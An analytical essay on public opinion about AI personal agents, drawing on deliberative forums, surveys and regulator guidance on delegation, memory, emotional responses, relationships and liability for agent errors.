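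People were more divided on personal finance than its average suggests. It had the second-highest share of "none" answers (18.7%) but also the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17.0%). Its average is higher than expected given the caution in the Industry-Wide Forum, possibly because the tasks were less risky. They mostly involved analysing and organising information, such as credit scores and bank accounts. Apart from managing subscriptions, none of them clearly required an agent to commit the user's money.

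Respondents would also pay little for the help. The median was $5 a month for an automated version of a task, and in 30.5% of answers they would pay nothing. For travel, the area with the highest average score, the median one-time price was $5, as low as for mental health. Respondents may expect travel websites to include such help for free. But if saved time is the main attraction of agents, these respondents either did not expect automating the tasks to save them much time or did not value that time highly.

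Wheeler and colleagues then looked for attitudes associated with wanting more automation. Their statistical model estimates how each factor is related to the 0-to-4 score, holding the others constant, and accounts for each person having answered nine times.

| Factor | Associated change in score |
|---|---|
| Trust in the agent to do this task, per step on a five-point scale | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to take the lead in a human-AI team, per step | +0.20 |
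| Having used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
| Expecting to save money, per step | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, per step | −0.08 |
| Concern about privacy, per step | No clear association |
| Effect of the task on one's own well-being or identity, per step | No clear association |

Trust has by far the strongest association. A respondent who trusted the agent "a lot" scored about 0.95 higher than an otherwise similar one who trusted it "a little", which is more than the gap between travel and mental health. Part of this association is almost true by definition, because people who would not trust an agent with a task are unlikely to want the agent to do it.

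Earlier use of AI may make people more willing to delegate, as it seems to among programmers using Claude Code. Willingness could also lead to use, since people who are keen to hand over a task are the most likely to have tried AI for it. If use does make people more willing, taking part in a forum could do so too, by leading them to use AI. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after the 2024 deliberation, according to CDDRL.

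### Whether risk explains the line

Under the rule about coffee filters and flights, only the time saved and the chance and cost of a mistake matter. These factors are enough to explain the Industry-Wide Forum's findings. The rule permits low-risk tasks and excludes high-risk ones unless final approval or privacy protection reduces the expected loss. The importance of trust fits too, because people who trust an agent expect it to make fewer mistakes. But trust may also mean, for example, confidence that the agent will choose the best hotel for the user rather than one that pays its developer a commission. The survey's question about trust does not separate these meanings.

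Creative work fits the rule badly. A mediocre short story does its author almost no harm, and respondents worried less about privacy in creative work than in most other areas. Yet they wanted to automate it about half a point less than travel, and no more than physical health, probably because many people write stories for enjoyment. In the 2024 forum, participants came to agree that agents help people become more creative. This is compatible with the American result, since a writer may want help with a plot but not want an agent to write the story.

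The finding on fulfillment also suggests that a task's meaning matters separately from its risk. Among people who trusted the agent equally and expected the same savings, those who worried more about losing fulfillment wanted less automation. The effect is small, with the score only about 0.3 lower for people who were "extremely worried" than for those who were "not at all worried". But this is an average across all 45 tasks, including expense claims, which few people would miss. Wheeler and colleagues did not test whether the effect was larger for creative work or learning.

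Mental health is harder to interpret because respondents' reluctance has more than one possible cause. They trusted agents least in this area, and they were as concerned about privacy as in personal finance and more concerned than in any other area. Risk alone might explain their reluctance, but some mental health activities, such as keeping a journal to work through a bad week, also lose their purpose when someone else does them. When respondents described what they wanted from AI in moments of emotional distress, 91.9% of the answers mentioned help or collaboration.

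Respondents who thought that a task strongly affected their own well-being, or that of people they cared about, wanted about as much automation as everyone else. This is only weak evidence that risk doesn't matter, because the statistical model is poorly suited to detecting an effect of risk. Risk varies most between tasks, such as a packing list and a medication schedule, and the model largely removes those differences by controlling for the area of life and for which task a person saw. It also holds trust constant, so if people distrust agents with risky tasks, the effect of risk will show up as an effect of trust.

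In the Industry-Wide Forum, privacy safeguards made people more open to risky tasks, while in the survey, concern about privacy made no clear difference after controlling for trust. These findings can both be true if safeguards work by making people trust the agent more.

People may also want the final say for its own sake. Among respondents who trusted the AI equally, those who wanted it to take the lead also wanted more automation. So believing an agent is competent is partly separate from being willing to let it direct the work. Respondents also trusted agents less when no human was involved, giving agents working alone an average trust rating of 3.02 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI working together.

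Their written answers show that someone can want an AI to do a task but still want to make the decision. For appointment scheduling, 76.8% of answers described the AI doing the task itself. One respondent wanted it to find a time but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wrote that an AI adjusting health routines should act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". A similar arrangement made forum participants more open to medical tasks. A badly timed appointment is usually easy to move, so the first respondent may have cared less about mistakes than about deciding how to spend the day.

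Two quotations are weak evidence, and even a small inconvenience is a kind of risk. Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one feature of a task at a time, such as whether the flight an agent books is refundable, and offering each version with and without final approval. If demand for approval disappeared when the ticket was refundable, risk would be enough to explain it. If many people still wanted to approve a booking they could cancel for free, they would value the final say in its own right. Wheeler and colleagues chose their tasks to cover as much of everyday life as possible and did not vary them in this way.

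## Memory, emotional responses and personal relationships

To choose a good time for a dental appointment, an agent needs information about when its user works, how long she takes to cross town and whether she minds early mornings. It can collect this information by recording what she says and does, or she can decide what it keeps. Participants in the 2024 forum rated both arrangements. They also considered whether an agent should respond to its user's feelings and what part it may play in her dealings with other people.

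### What an agent remembers

Learning by default takes no effort from the user. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Me, Forget Me Not* describes an extreme version, in which the agent keeps every prompt and document, draws on email and workplace messages, and stores whatever it can infer from them. Such an agent would be the best equipped to handle tasks, but its inferences could be wrong. Suppose a woman booked aisle seats on her last three trips because she was travelling with a small child. The agent may record that she prefers the aisle and book one when she travels alone and would rather have the window, and she might never find out why.

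A user who chooses what the agent learns can let it keep her meal preferences but not information about her health. However, she has to open the settings, guess which facts will be useful and return when something changes. This design differs most from learning by default for people who never open the settings. Their agent knows very little about them if they have to choose what it learns, but records everything it can if it learns by default.

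According to CDDRL, participants in 2024 preferred active choices over both default memory and an agent that asks only once. Such an agent would probably ask on the first day, when the user knows least about how it will use the answer.

Default memory was still popular. Tsoi reports that support after deliberation ranged from 58.1% in South Africa to 82.8% in Nigeria. If that range covers all five countries, a majority also supported default memory in India, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Settings that let users select and update what the agent remembers were also popular in South Africa and in Nigeria, where 90.9% of participants supported them. At least 73.7% of Nigerian participants must therefore have supported both designs.

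Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that approval of settings that users select and update rose by 17.9 points, more than approval of any other proposal. Hernandez Marquez's *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* finds that men were consistently more willing than women to let agents remember their past behaviour. CDDRL describes gender as neither a significant nor a consistent influence across the proposals, which may be true of the five countries together but hides the difference in Turkey.

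The organisers summarise the memory results slightly differently. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes that participants supported memory "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* uses "as long as", which makes these safeguards a condition of support rather than a preference. The Nigerian figures fit the lab's wording better, although even that proposal left users some control because they could change the default.

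The 2023 forum on chatbots gives a clearer idea of how much each safeguard matters, because participants rated the same use of their past conversations with no safeguard, with one and with two. With 336 to 414 participants per country, the margin of error is about 5 points. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's full report gives these levels of support after deliberation:

| A chatbot should use past conversations to improve the user's experience | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
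|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| If the user is informed | 77.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% |

Informing the user raised support by 40 to 50 points, and adding access and deletion raised it by another 3 to 7 points. Deletion could matter more than this suggests, because about three-quarters of participants had already accepted the version without it, leaving little room for support to rise. But the first row is the only one that a majority rejected or failed to support, and support for it fell during deliberation in all four countries.

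An agent that reads a user's email learns things the user never told it. The nearest equivalent in 2023 was a chatbot that uses people's online activity to personalise its responses. With the user's permission, 83.2% of Brazilians and 58.4% of Germans supported this. When permission was not mentioned, German support was 32.1%. German participants were much more comfortable with a chatbot that reuses their conversations than with one that collects information elsewhere. In every country, between 57.0% and 64.6% of participants also supported standardised responses that use no personal data.

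More recent results from India are similar. In the Indian part of a November 2025 forum on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 261 people how the glasses should determine what to capture. During deliberation, support for glasses that constantly process the surroundings and choose what to capture automatically fell from 52.5% to 39.4%, and opposition rose from 30.1% to 51.8%. (The lab's text gives the final support as 29.4%, but only the 39.4% in its table adds up.) Support was 81.2% for glasses that capture only what the wearer directs and 76.1% for glasses that ask first.

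Participants worried that their data could leak and that the glasses would record bystanders without their consent. They made an exception for people with disabilities, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings without constant requests for permission. The sample was 62% male and 18% rural, so it is a rough guide to opinion in a mostly rural country. Still, the result suggests that acceptance of an agent that remembers past bookings by default does not extend to one that watches everything by default.

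Users' choices about what an agent remembers matter only if the system carries them out. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the design of an agent's memory as a trade-off between usefulness and privacy. It examines how that design affects how well the agent personalises its help, how easily someone could extract stored information, and how faithfully the agent deletes it. Deletion can fail without the user noticing. For example, a woman might tell her agent that she is pregnant and later delete the conversation. If the agent had already made a separate note to look out for baby clothes, that note would remain and could still reveal her pregnancy.

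The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) proposes giving users control of the memory that individual services now hold. It notes that companies such as Uber and Expedia hold a person's travel patterns, while Amazon holds her purchases. Under the proposal, she would govern a single store of personal context that moves with her between tools, and would share parts of it according to who is asking and for what purpose. A travel agent could see her passport name, and a health app could see her medication. This would extend the selected and updated memory that participants favoured to many agents at once. It would also put a great deal of information in one place, and users would have to put more effort into managing it, when default memory is attractive because it spares them that effort.

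### Clarifying questions and cultural tailoring

An agent can also learn by asking clarifying questions, which participants in 2024 favoured. Unlike silent inference, a question lets the user see what the agent is about to assume. The agent can then use the answer for the current task and delete it afterwards. Serban found that Indian participants became significantly more supportive of agents that nudge their users.

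An agent that remembers less has to ask more questions or guess more often. If booking a trip depends on eight facts about the traveller, an agent with no memory has to ask for any it doesn't guess, up to eight each time, while one allowed to keep six has at most two to ask for. Someone who wants an agent to remember little and interrupt rarely will therefore have to accept some guessing. Some programmers stopped reading permission prompts, which suggests that travellers asked eight questions per trip would soon answer carelessly.

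Asking the user questions matters most where a wrong guess would offend as well as inconvenience them. Participants in 2024, like those in the Industry-Wide Forum, preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. Yadav's *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* reports that support for such tailoring grew there during deliberation. Hernandez Marquez found significant support in Turkey for personalised answers over standardised ones.

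The 2024 summaries do not specify how an agent should find out which culture to adapt to, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants in the Industry-Wide Forum preferred agents to ask users rather than infer it. Location and language are poor evidence of how someone lives. A man writing to his agent in English from Riyadh might be a Saudi banker or a nurse from Manila, and the two may want different restaurants during Ramadan.

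Asking people about their religion is also difficult, because they may not want to tell a company. A designer can avoid this by having the agent ask about the task instead, for example, "Should I leave out restaurants that serve alcohol?" The answer gives the agent the information it needs and records less about the person than a question about faith would.

Not everyone would want an agent to follow whatever norms it finds. In 2023, participants considered whether chatbots should draw on the perspectives of a user's national organisations. Support ranged from 30.0% in Germany to 43.7% in Brazil if the chatbot did so regardless of how those organisations treat human rights and marginalised groups. It ranged from 61.3% in Brazil to 70.4% in Germany if perspectives that violate human rights or marginalise some groups were excluded. These proposals were about chatbots' answers, but the same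 issue arises for agents that act. A landlord could directly tell his agent to ignore enquiries from people of another religion. The agent would then have accurate information about what he wants, but the instruction would still be unacceptable.

### How the agent responds to feelings

If an airline cancels a user's flight at midnight and she sounds exhausted, an agent that responds to emotional cues could offer the two best alternatives instead of a list of thirty. The same ability would also let it notice that she is lonely and use that to keep her talking.

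The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that participants in 2024 favoured human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues. CDDRL adds that they preferred users to be informed when an agent does this. Nigeria was the most supportive country and South Africa the least. Support in Nigeria was especially strong when the user is informed, with 88.5% of participants there approving. Serban describes Indians as more cautious about human-like interaction than about personalisation in general, and before they deliberated, social interaction was the use of AI that excited them least.

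The 2023 results, from four other countries, show a similar preference for being told. They also cover romance, which the summaries of the 2024 forum do not mention. The figures again measure support after deliberation.

| Proposal about chatbots in 2023 | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 23.6% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
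| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 63.4% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Use emotional cues to offer support, only if the user is informed | 68.0% | 76.3% | 69.2% | 61.3% |
| Use conversational tactics to draw out the user's deepest feelings, only if the user is informed | 71.2% | 56.2% | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
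| Let informed users do as they like, including romantic relationships | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.6% |
| Let users do as they like within legal bounds, informed or not | 63.7% | 47.3% | 47.5% | 41.8% |

Few people wanted a chatbot that passes for human without the user's knowledge, but more than half in every country accepted a human-like one if the user knows it is a chatbot. When participants placed themselves on a scale between human-like and not human-like, Spain was the only country where a majority (53.7%) favoured human-like chatbots. Many people seem willing to accept human-like behaviour without particularly wanting it.

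German participants also distinguished between noticing feelings and drawing them out. Their support for using emotional cues was 20 points higher than their support for conversational tactics that get users to express their deepest thoughts. The lab reports that the tactics were less popular than the cues in all four countries, but its table shows they were more popular in Brazil. Both proposals described the purpose as supporting the user, and neither covered a system that uses the same tactics to sell something or lengthen the conversation.

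"Informed" could mean a line in the terms of service or a reminder every few minutes. The 2023 forum asked participants how often users should be told, but only about the fact that they are talking to a bot. Support for a notice at every response fell during deliberation, from 21.6% to 6% in Spain and from 33.6% to 19% in the United States. The most popular single option in every country was to tell users when they first register, with 39% to 49%. But about half of participants (47% to 56%) wanted more than that, either periodic reminders or a notice at every response. An agent that reads emotions has more reason to repeat the notice, because a user can remember that it is a machine and still not realise that it is analysing her voice for signs of emotion.

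### Friendship and romance

A person who wants an agent to notice stress does not necessarily want its friendship. A hotel guest may appreciate a receptionist who sees that he is tired and keeps the check-in short, without wanting a personal relationship with her. The 88.5% approval in Nigeria was for a way of responding, provided the user knows about it, and does not show how many people want an agent as a friend or partner.

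Participants' views on loneliness also make the wider interpretation doubtful. Support for the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI fell during the 2024 forum. In 2023, when the claim was about chatbots, support rose by 10.6 points in Spain, 7.6 in Germany and 5.7 in the United States, and barely changed in Brazil. Even so, the 2023 claim ended with majority support only in Spain, and before deliberation it had the least support of eight statements about chatbots in every country except Brazil. The two forums had different participants and briefings and slightly different wording, so the change of direction does not show that opinion turned against AI companions between 2023 and 2024. Participants were also predicting whether AI would make people less lonely, not judging whether companionship with AI is good.

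Around three-quarters of the 2023 participants (72.8% to 78.2%) wanted chatbots to go no further than friendly companionship, and only about 37% would let informed users have romantic relationships with them. Those who favoured this limit did not necessarily favour AI friends, because someone who finds AI friendship sad or pointless can still vote to stop it from turning into romance.

Support for romance also depended on whether the proposal named it. One proposal would let users interact with chatbots in any way they desire "within legal bounds", which would allow romantic relationships wherever they are legal, whether or not the user is informed. Although it was more permissive than the proposal that named romance, it was more popular in all four countries, by 26 points in Brazil. At least 41.9% of Brazilians supported both this freedom and the limit to friendly companionship. Some may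 have wanted companies rather than the law to set limits, but many had probably not thought of romance until they read the word.

The press covered the results late and made them seem recent. In April 2025, Social Media Today described the 1,545 participants in the 2023 forum as "recently surveyed", although their answers were about eighteen months old and Meta had released them a year earlier in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Digital Information World followed three days later, and Mr Branding's *Study Finds Openness to AI’s Utility But Concern Grows Over Chatbots* (2025), a repost of that article, gives the same sample.

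The lab had just published its report on the 2024 forum under the same main title as its report on the 2023 forum, which may explain the confusion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* lists both articles as coverage of the 2024 results, although they describe how Germans and Brazilians rated chatbots rather than what Indians or Nigerians think of agents.

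The lab's figures hardly support another Social Media Today claim, that most participants were comfortable with chatbots discussing potentially offensive topics. Even if users are informed, allowing such discussions had only a bare majority in Spain and the United States and no majority in Brazil or Germany. For chatbots designed as assistants, which are closest to agents, support was between 33.3% and 40.7%.

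Newer surveys suggest that companionship with AI is common and that younger people are more hopeful about it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, two-thirds of respondents used AI for emotional support at least monthly. This figure measures use rather than preference, and some respondents may have had nobody else to talk to. Watchmen Daily Journal's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of young adults expected AI romantic companionship to improve human happiness over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over. Like the claim about loneliness, this is a prediction, and young people who expect others to benefit may not want such a companion themselves.

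Research on people who already use AI companions gives some support to the 2024 participants' doubts. Stanford University (2026) describes a study by Zhang and Zhao in which intense chatbot use was associated with lower well-being among people with small social networks, most strongly when they used chatbots for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with their companions also tended to have lower well-being, although confiding in other humans usually has the opposite association. Some intense users, who found their chatbot use meaningful or took pride in it, scored well on well-being. These are correlations, and unhappiness may lead people to use chatbots. Still, the findings give designers reason to be careful about combining emotional responses with long memory, which participants approved separately. An agent with both features encourages users to confide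 in it and stores what they tell it.

### The agent's part in other relationships

An agent can also affect the user's friends and relatives, who, unlike the user, cannot change its settings. When it writes to the user's sister, the message may look like the user wrote it. The Collective Intelligence Project describes this as a blurring of the boundary between "acting for us and acting as us".

CDDRL reports that participants in 2024 found it more acceptable for agents to help users with real-life relationships when the other person was informed. Yadav reports that support for help without the other person's knowledge fell during deliberation in Saudi Arabia. It also fell slightly in Turkey, where Hernandez Marquez found that opinion was mixed from the start. Indian participants were cautious about agents in relationships generally.

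The 2023 forum measured support for a chatbot helping users with "relationships with other humans", though the proposals appeared under a heading about romance. If the other person didn't know about the help, between 18.3% (Germany) and 29.0% (Brazil) of participants supported it, and a majority in every country opposed it. If the other person knew, support rose to between 52.1% (United States) and 61.6% (Germany). About a fifth of participants in each country still opposed the help, so secrecy was not their only objection.

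The Industry-Wide Forum supports the same rule from the recipient's side. Meta reports that participants in 2025 consistently prioritized being told when they are interacting with an AI agent. This principle applies to personal agents as well as company agents, such as one that answers for an airline. By this principle, a woman who gets a birthday message from her brother's agent should know that it came from an agent.

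The effect of disclosing that an AI wrote a message depends on the message's purpose. An agent that moves a lunch from Tuesday to Thursday can add "sent by my AI assistant" and nobody minds. In a condolence letter to a friend whose father has died, the same line defeats the purpose, because the friend wants to know that someone took the time to think of her. An honest user would have to write the letter himself, perhaps with some help on the wording. The published proposals treat help with relationships as one category, so they do not show whether participants would require disclosure for the lunch message, or whether they would accept an AI-written condolence letter even with disclosure.

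Informing the other person also doesn't settle what the agent may remember about her. To write a good birthday message to the user's sister, the agent may draw on her address, her divorce and last year's quarrel, all of which came from the user. Settings that let the user select and update what the agent remembers give her no say. The Indian participants who objected that AI glasses would record people who "may not want to be captured" raised the same problem, although a bystander can at least see the glasses.

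## Who should answer for an agent's mistakes

When an agent pays the wrong person, "accountability" can mean repairing the error, bearing its cost or deserving the blame, and each can fall to someone different. Similarly, if a courier breaks a vase during a delivery, the shop may send a new one, the courier's insurer may pay for it, and the driver may be to blame for taking a corner too fast.

The Collective Intelligence Project reports that in the sixth round of Global Dialogues, 94% of people who use AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when AI makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents said it was very important to have automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI. Most held the builders of AI primarily accountable, ahead of users and regulators.

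### What the survey's answers mean

The 94% figure covers only people who use AI daily for work, although the project calls the expectation of human backup "nearly universal". If these users made up half of the sample, the share of all respondents who want a person to step in could be anywhere from 47% to 97%. It is probably near the top of that range, since people who rarely use AI have little reason to be happier about facing its mistakes alone. But daily work users may have been picturing a colleague who corrects an AI-written report rather than a support line that recovers a lost payment.

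The finding on refunds shows only how much people want them. The project's summary doesn't mention who would fund them or whether respondents would pay more for an agent that included them.

"Builders" is the vaguest of the terms. A travel site's agent may run on a model that another company trained, and either company could count as the builder. The summary gives no percentage for "most". It names only users and regulators as alternatives, so it is unclear where respondents would have placed a bank or an airline. Few people would expect a regulator to refund a plane ticket, so some respondents may have been thinking about who should prevent mistakes rather than who should pay for them.

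Nearly half of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. The rest could still want builders held accountable, because a person can expect a company to answer for a faulty product under the laws that already apply to consumer products.

### Deliberation on responsibility

The organisers' published findings from the 2024 and 2025 forums include nothing on liability. Meta groups the 2025 results under oversight, transparency, cultural adaptation and trust. The closest topic is final approval, which concerns how to prevent mistakes. People can agree on that without agreeing on who should be liable when a mistake still happens.

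The evidence on refunds and builder responsibility therefore comes from a survey without deliberation. In a briefing, respondents would have heard that refunds raise prices, that some customers would make false claims, and that several companies may have contributed to one error. Support might or might not survive those arguments. In India, support for AI glasses that automatically choose what to capture fell by 13 points after people discussed the idea.

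One deliberation did cover legal responsibility for AI, though not for agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll held in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law. It involved 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal duties of developers and deployers. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built it.)

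The lab's account of the event gives no results on notice, appeal or human review, and leaves the findings to a separate final report. Even with those results, any comparison between Colorado and the rest of the country would be rough, because a sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 points.

The law concerns automated decisions about people, such as a landlord's software that scores a tenant's application and turns him down. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit, the deployer, here the landlord, must then give him a statement of reasons, a chance to correct his data and, if feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer. He cannot sue under the act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

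Colorado has since reworked these rights. Under a 2026 bill, as summarised by the Colorado General Assembly, the deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the system's role in plain language, and the consumer can request "meaningful human review". By August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) was drafting rules on how companies should verify who is making such a request.

The rejected tenant did not choose the landlord's software, gave it no instructions and could not have switched it off. A person whose own agent makes a mistake may have picked an unreliable agent, given it a vague instruction and left it running. Participants' views on the Colorado law would therefore be of little help in deciding how much responsibility a user should carry. They would be more relevant to how mistakes are corrected, since the tenant and the agent's user both want a human with the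 power to review what happened. But while a reviewer can reopen a rental application, they may be unable to recover money that a stranger has spent.

### The case for builder responsibility

Builders know the most about how an agent fails. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain in November 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces consumer protection law there, wrote at the time that suppliers of agents "will always have far more information than their customers do" and concluded that suppliers are responsible for understanding the risks and acting on them.

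A builder can also correct a fault for every customer at once, and will have more reason to do so if it bears the losses. Suppose an agent makes a million payments a month and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account, at an average loss of £500. Its customers lose £50,000 a month in total. An extra check on the recipient's details would cost the builder £10,000 a month and halve the errors, preventing £25,000 of losses. But if customers bear those losses, the builder gains only fewer complaints and a better reputation. If it has to refund them, adding the check leaves it £15,000 a month better off.

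Individual customers are badly placed to do the same job. In this example, the expected loss on each payment is five pence, which hardly justifies getting out a bank statement to compare account numbers.

A full refund scheme would add the same five pence to the cost of each payment, leaving aside administration and fraud. The builder would pay the refunds, but its customers would probably fund them through higher prices. Respondents who want automatic refunds may be asking for something like insurance, which pays out without anyone having to prove fault. If so, a person could want refunds without believing that builders are to blame, and vice versa.

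PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that existing US law cannot hold an agent legally responsible, so a person or a company has to bear the loss from its mistakes.

A builder that must refund everything can limit its costs by making the agent do less. For instance, the agent could refuse payments above £50, which would rule out many errands that customers would gladly have risked. Customers who are sure of a refund also have less reason to check what they approve.

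### Sharing the responsibility

Several companies usually contribute to what an agent does. One trains the model, another builds the agent on it, and a bank carries out the payment. A policy group in Colorado considered a similar chain of companies when it discussed how to implement the state's law. The public radio station KUNC (2026) reports that the group wanted developers and deployers to be liable according to the role each played in what went wrong.

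This gives every company a reason to fix its own part, but it can be hard on the customer. She sees only that her money is gone and cannot find out whether the model misread her message or the bank's system returned the wrong account. The company she deals with could refund her at once and recover the money from the others later. This would give the public the automatic refunds it wanted without requiring the refunding company to accept the blame.

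Having one company issue the refund would work only if the law let that company recover the money from the others involved. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

Users can also be at fault, for example by typing the wrong amount, raising the agent's spending limit or dismissing a clear warning. They sometimes know things that no builder could, such as which of two friends called Sam they mean. If builders refunded every loss, careful customers would pay for other customers' carelessness.

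A user is most plausibly responsible for a mistake when she approved the very step that went wrong. A human assistant who asked "Shall I send it to this account?" and heard "yes" would feel entitled to share the blame. But when prompts are frequent, approval is weak evidence that the user considered the decision, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. If tapping "approve" made the user bear the loss, companies would also have a financial reason to ask for more approvals, and users would give each one less attention. It would be fairer to make her responsibility depend on whether the screen showed the mistake plainly and whether she had a realistic chance of noticing it.

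### A wrong transfer

Suppose a woman asks her agent to pay her plumber, Dan Morris, £480. The agent sends the money to Dan Morrison, a former flatmate in her contacts. The plumber adds a £20 late fee to his bill. The table shows how the survey's answers apply to this error, with and without final approval, and to a mistake she makes herself.

| What happened | Is it an AI-caused mistake that calls for a refund? | Who is to blame? |
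|---|---|---|
| The agent paid without asking | Yes | The builder |
| The agent asked, the screen showed "Dan Morris", and the money went to Morrison | Yes | The builder |
| The agent asked, the screen showed "Dan Morrison", and she approved it | Unclear, because the agent chose wrongly and she accepted the choice | The builder in the first place, but perhaps the woman as well |
| She typed "Dan Morrison" by mistake | No | The woman, unless the builder should have spotted the slip |

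She would probably want a person's help in every version, even the last, where the error isn't the AI's. Somebody at the agent's company or the bank could contact Morrison and ask him to return the £480. If he does, only the late fee remains. If he has already spent it, their help won't be enough, and somebody has to absorb the loss.

The public's answers are clearest for the case where the agent paid without asking. Most people would hold the builder primarily accountable, and three-quarters think it very important that the user automatically gets her money back. Their answers don't settle whether the refund should include the £20 late fee, or which company should pay it, the one that sold her the agent or the one that trained the model.

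Her approval of the wrong name is harder to judge. Three-quarters of respondents wanted refunds for mistakes that AI causes, but the published summary does not cover mistakes that AI proposes and a person confirms. Some respondents would presumably refund her in full because the agent made the original error. Others might split the loss and give her £240, or give her nothing because she had the chance to stop it.

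It is also hard to prove what the woman saw when she approved the payment. She may honestly remember "Dan Morris" when the screen showed "Dan Morrison", and the builder probably holds the only record. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) lists audit logs and mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions among the safeguards for an imaginary shopping and finance agent. It also recommends clear liability if the agent "acts outside customer instructions". That principle settles the case where the agent paid without asking, since she had told it to pay the plumber, but not the case where she approved the payment, because her instruction named one man and her approval named another.

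### The British regulator's position

Like the public, the CMA holds companies responsible, but it assigns that responsibility a little differently. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds cannot blame its software supplier. The shop could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate its customers.

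That guidance covers agents that businesses use to deal with customers, and it makes the business answerable to the customer. Respondents to Global Dialogues instead named builders. Both views hold the same company responsible when it builds a personal agent and also sells it to the public, as Meta does with Muse.

The CMA requires that the terms and conditions for such agents contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta made its terms for Muse fairer to consumers after discussions with the regulator. But the CMA also urges customers to set permissions and approvals according to the risks they are "prepared to accept", which suggests that they may have to bear some losses themselves. It applies the same consumer law to agents as to other products and does not promise automatic refunds, so on refunds the public wanted more than the regulator offers.

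*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes the Financial Conduct Authority's concern that agents can make people's financial protections less clear, particularly once the agents begin to move money.

In the United States, Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for such mistakes "murky". *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Under terms that do this, the woman who wanted to pay her plumber would lose her £480 unless the agent's builder refunded her, either by choice or because the law required it. A bank can reply that it neither chose the agent nor could inspect it.

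## How comfort with delegation differed between countries

Of the five publics that deliberated in 2024, Nigerians were the most comfortable with agents that act alone and adapt to their users, and South Africans were the most cautious. Tsoi found that South Africans were less enthusiastic than Nigerians about agents that complete tasks autonomously. Support for default memory was also lower in South Africa (58.1%) than in Nigeria (82.8%).

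Both publics also wanted settings that let users choose what an agent remembers. More than 80% of participants wanted agents to teach users about personalised responses and data use, and Nigerian support for doing this in real time reached 92.9%. South Africans seem more cautious about what agents do unprompted than about agents in general.

India, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are harder to compare on comfort with delegation. Hernandez Marquez reported that Turkish participants generally supported agents that complete tasks autonomously to save time, even before deliberating. In India, Serban found that support for autonomy fell during deliberation when transparency was not guaranteed. In Saudi Arabia, Yadav found growing support for agents that offer users educational resources, which has little to do with autonomy.

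A broader measure ranks all five countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked participants whether AI has positive impacts on their everyday life, work and personal life, and combined the answers.

| Share who see positive impacts from AI | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
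| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |

After deliberation, Nigeria leads narrowly, but the top four countries are within 6 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance. South Africa differs more, at 19 points below the lowest of the four. The question is about benefits, though, and someone who finds AI useful may still want an agent to ask before it makes a payment.

### Whether chance could explain the memory gap

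Nigeria and South Africa differed by 24.7 points on default memory. The standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would typically vary from one pair of random samples to another, is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p is the share in favour in each country and n is the number of participants. If the 887 participants had been split equally, each country would have had about 177 and the standard error would be 4.7 points. But Serban reports that 271 people completed the second survey in India. If all of them deliberated, the other four countries averaged 154 participants each, which raises the standard error to 5.0 points. The gap is nearly five times this standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 35 points.

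This calculation treats participants as independent, although people in the same small group influence one another. If this raises the standard error by a fifth, to 6 points, the gap is still about four times the standard error.

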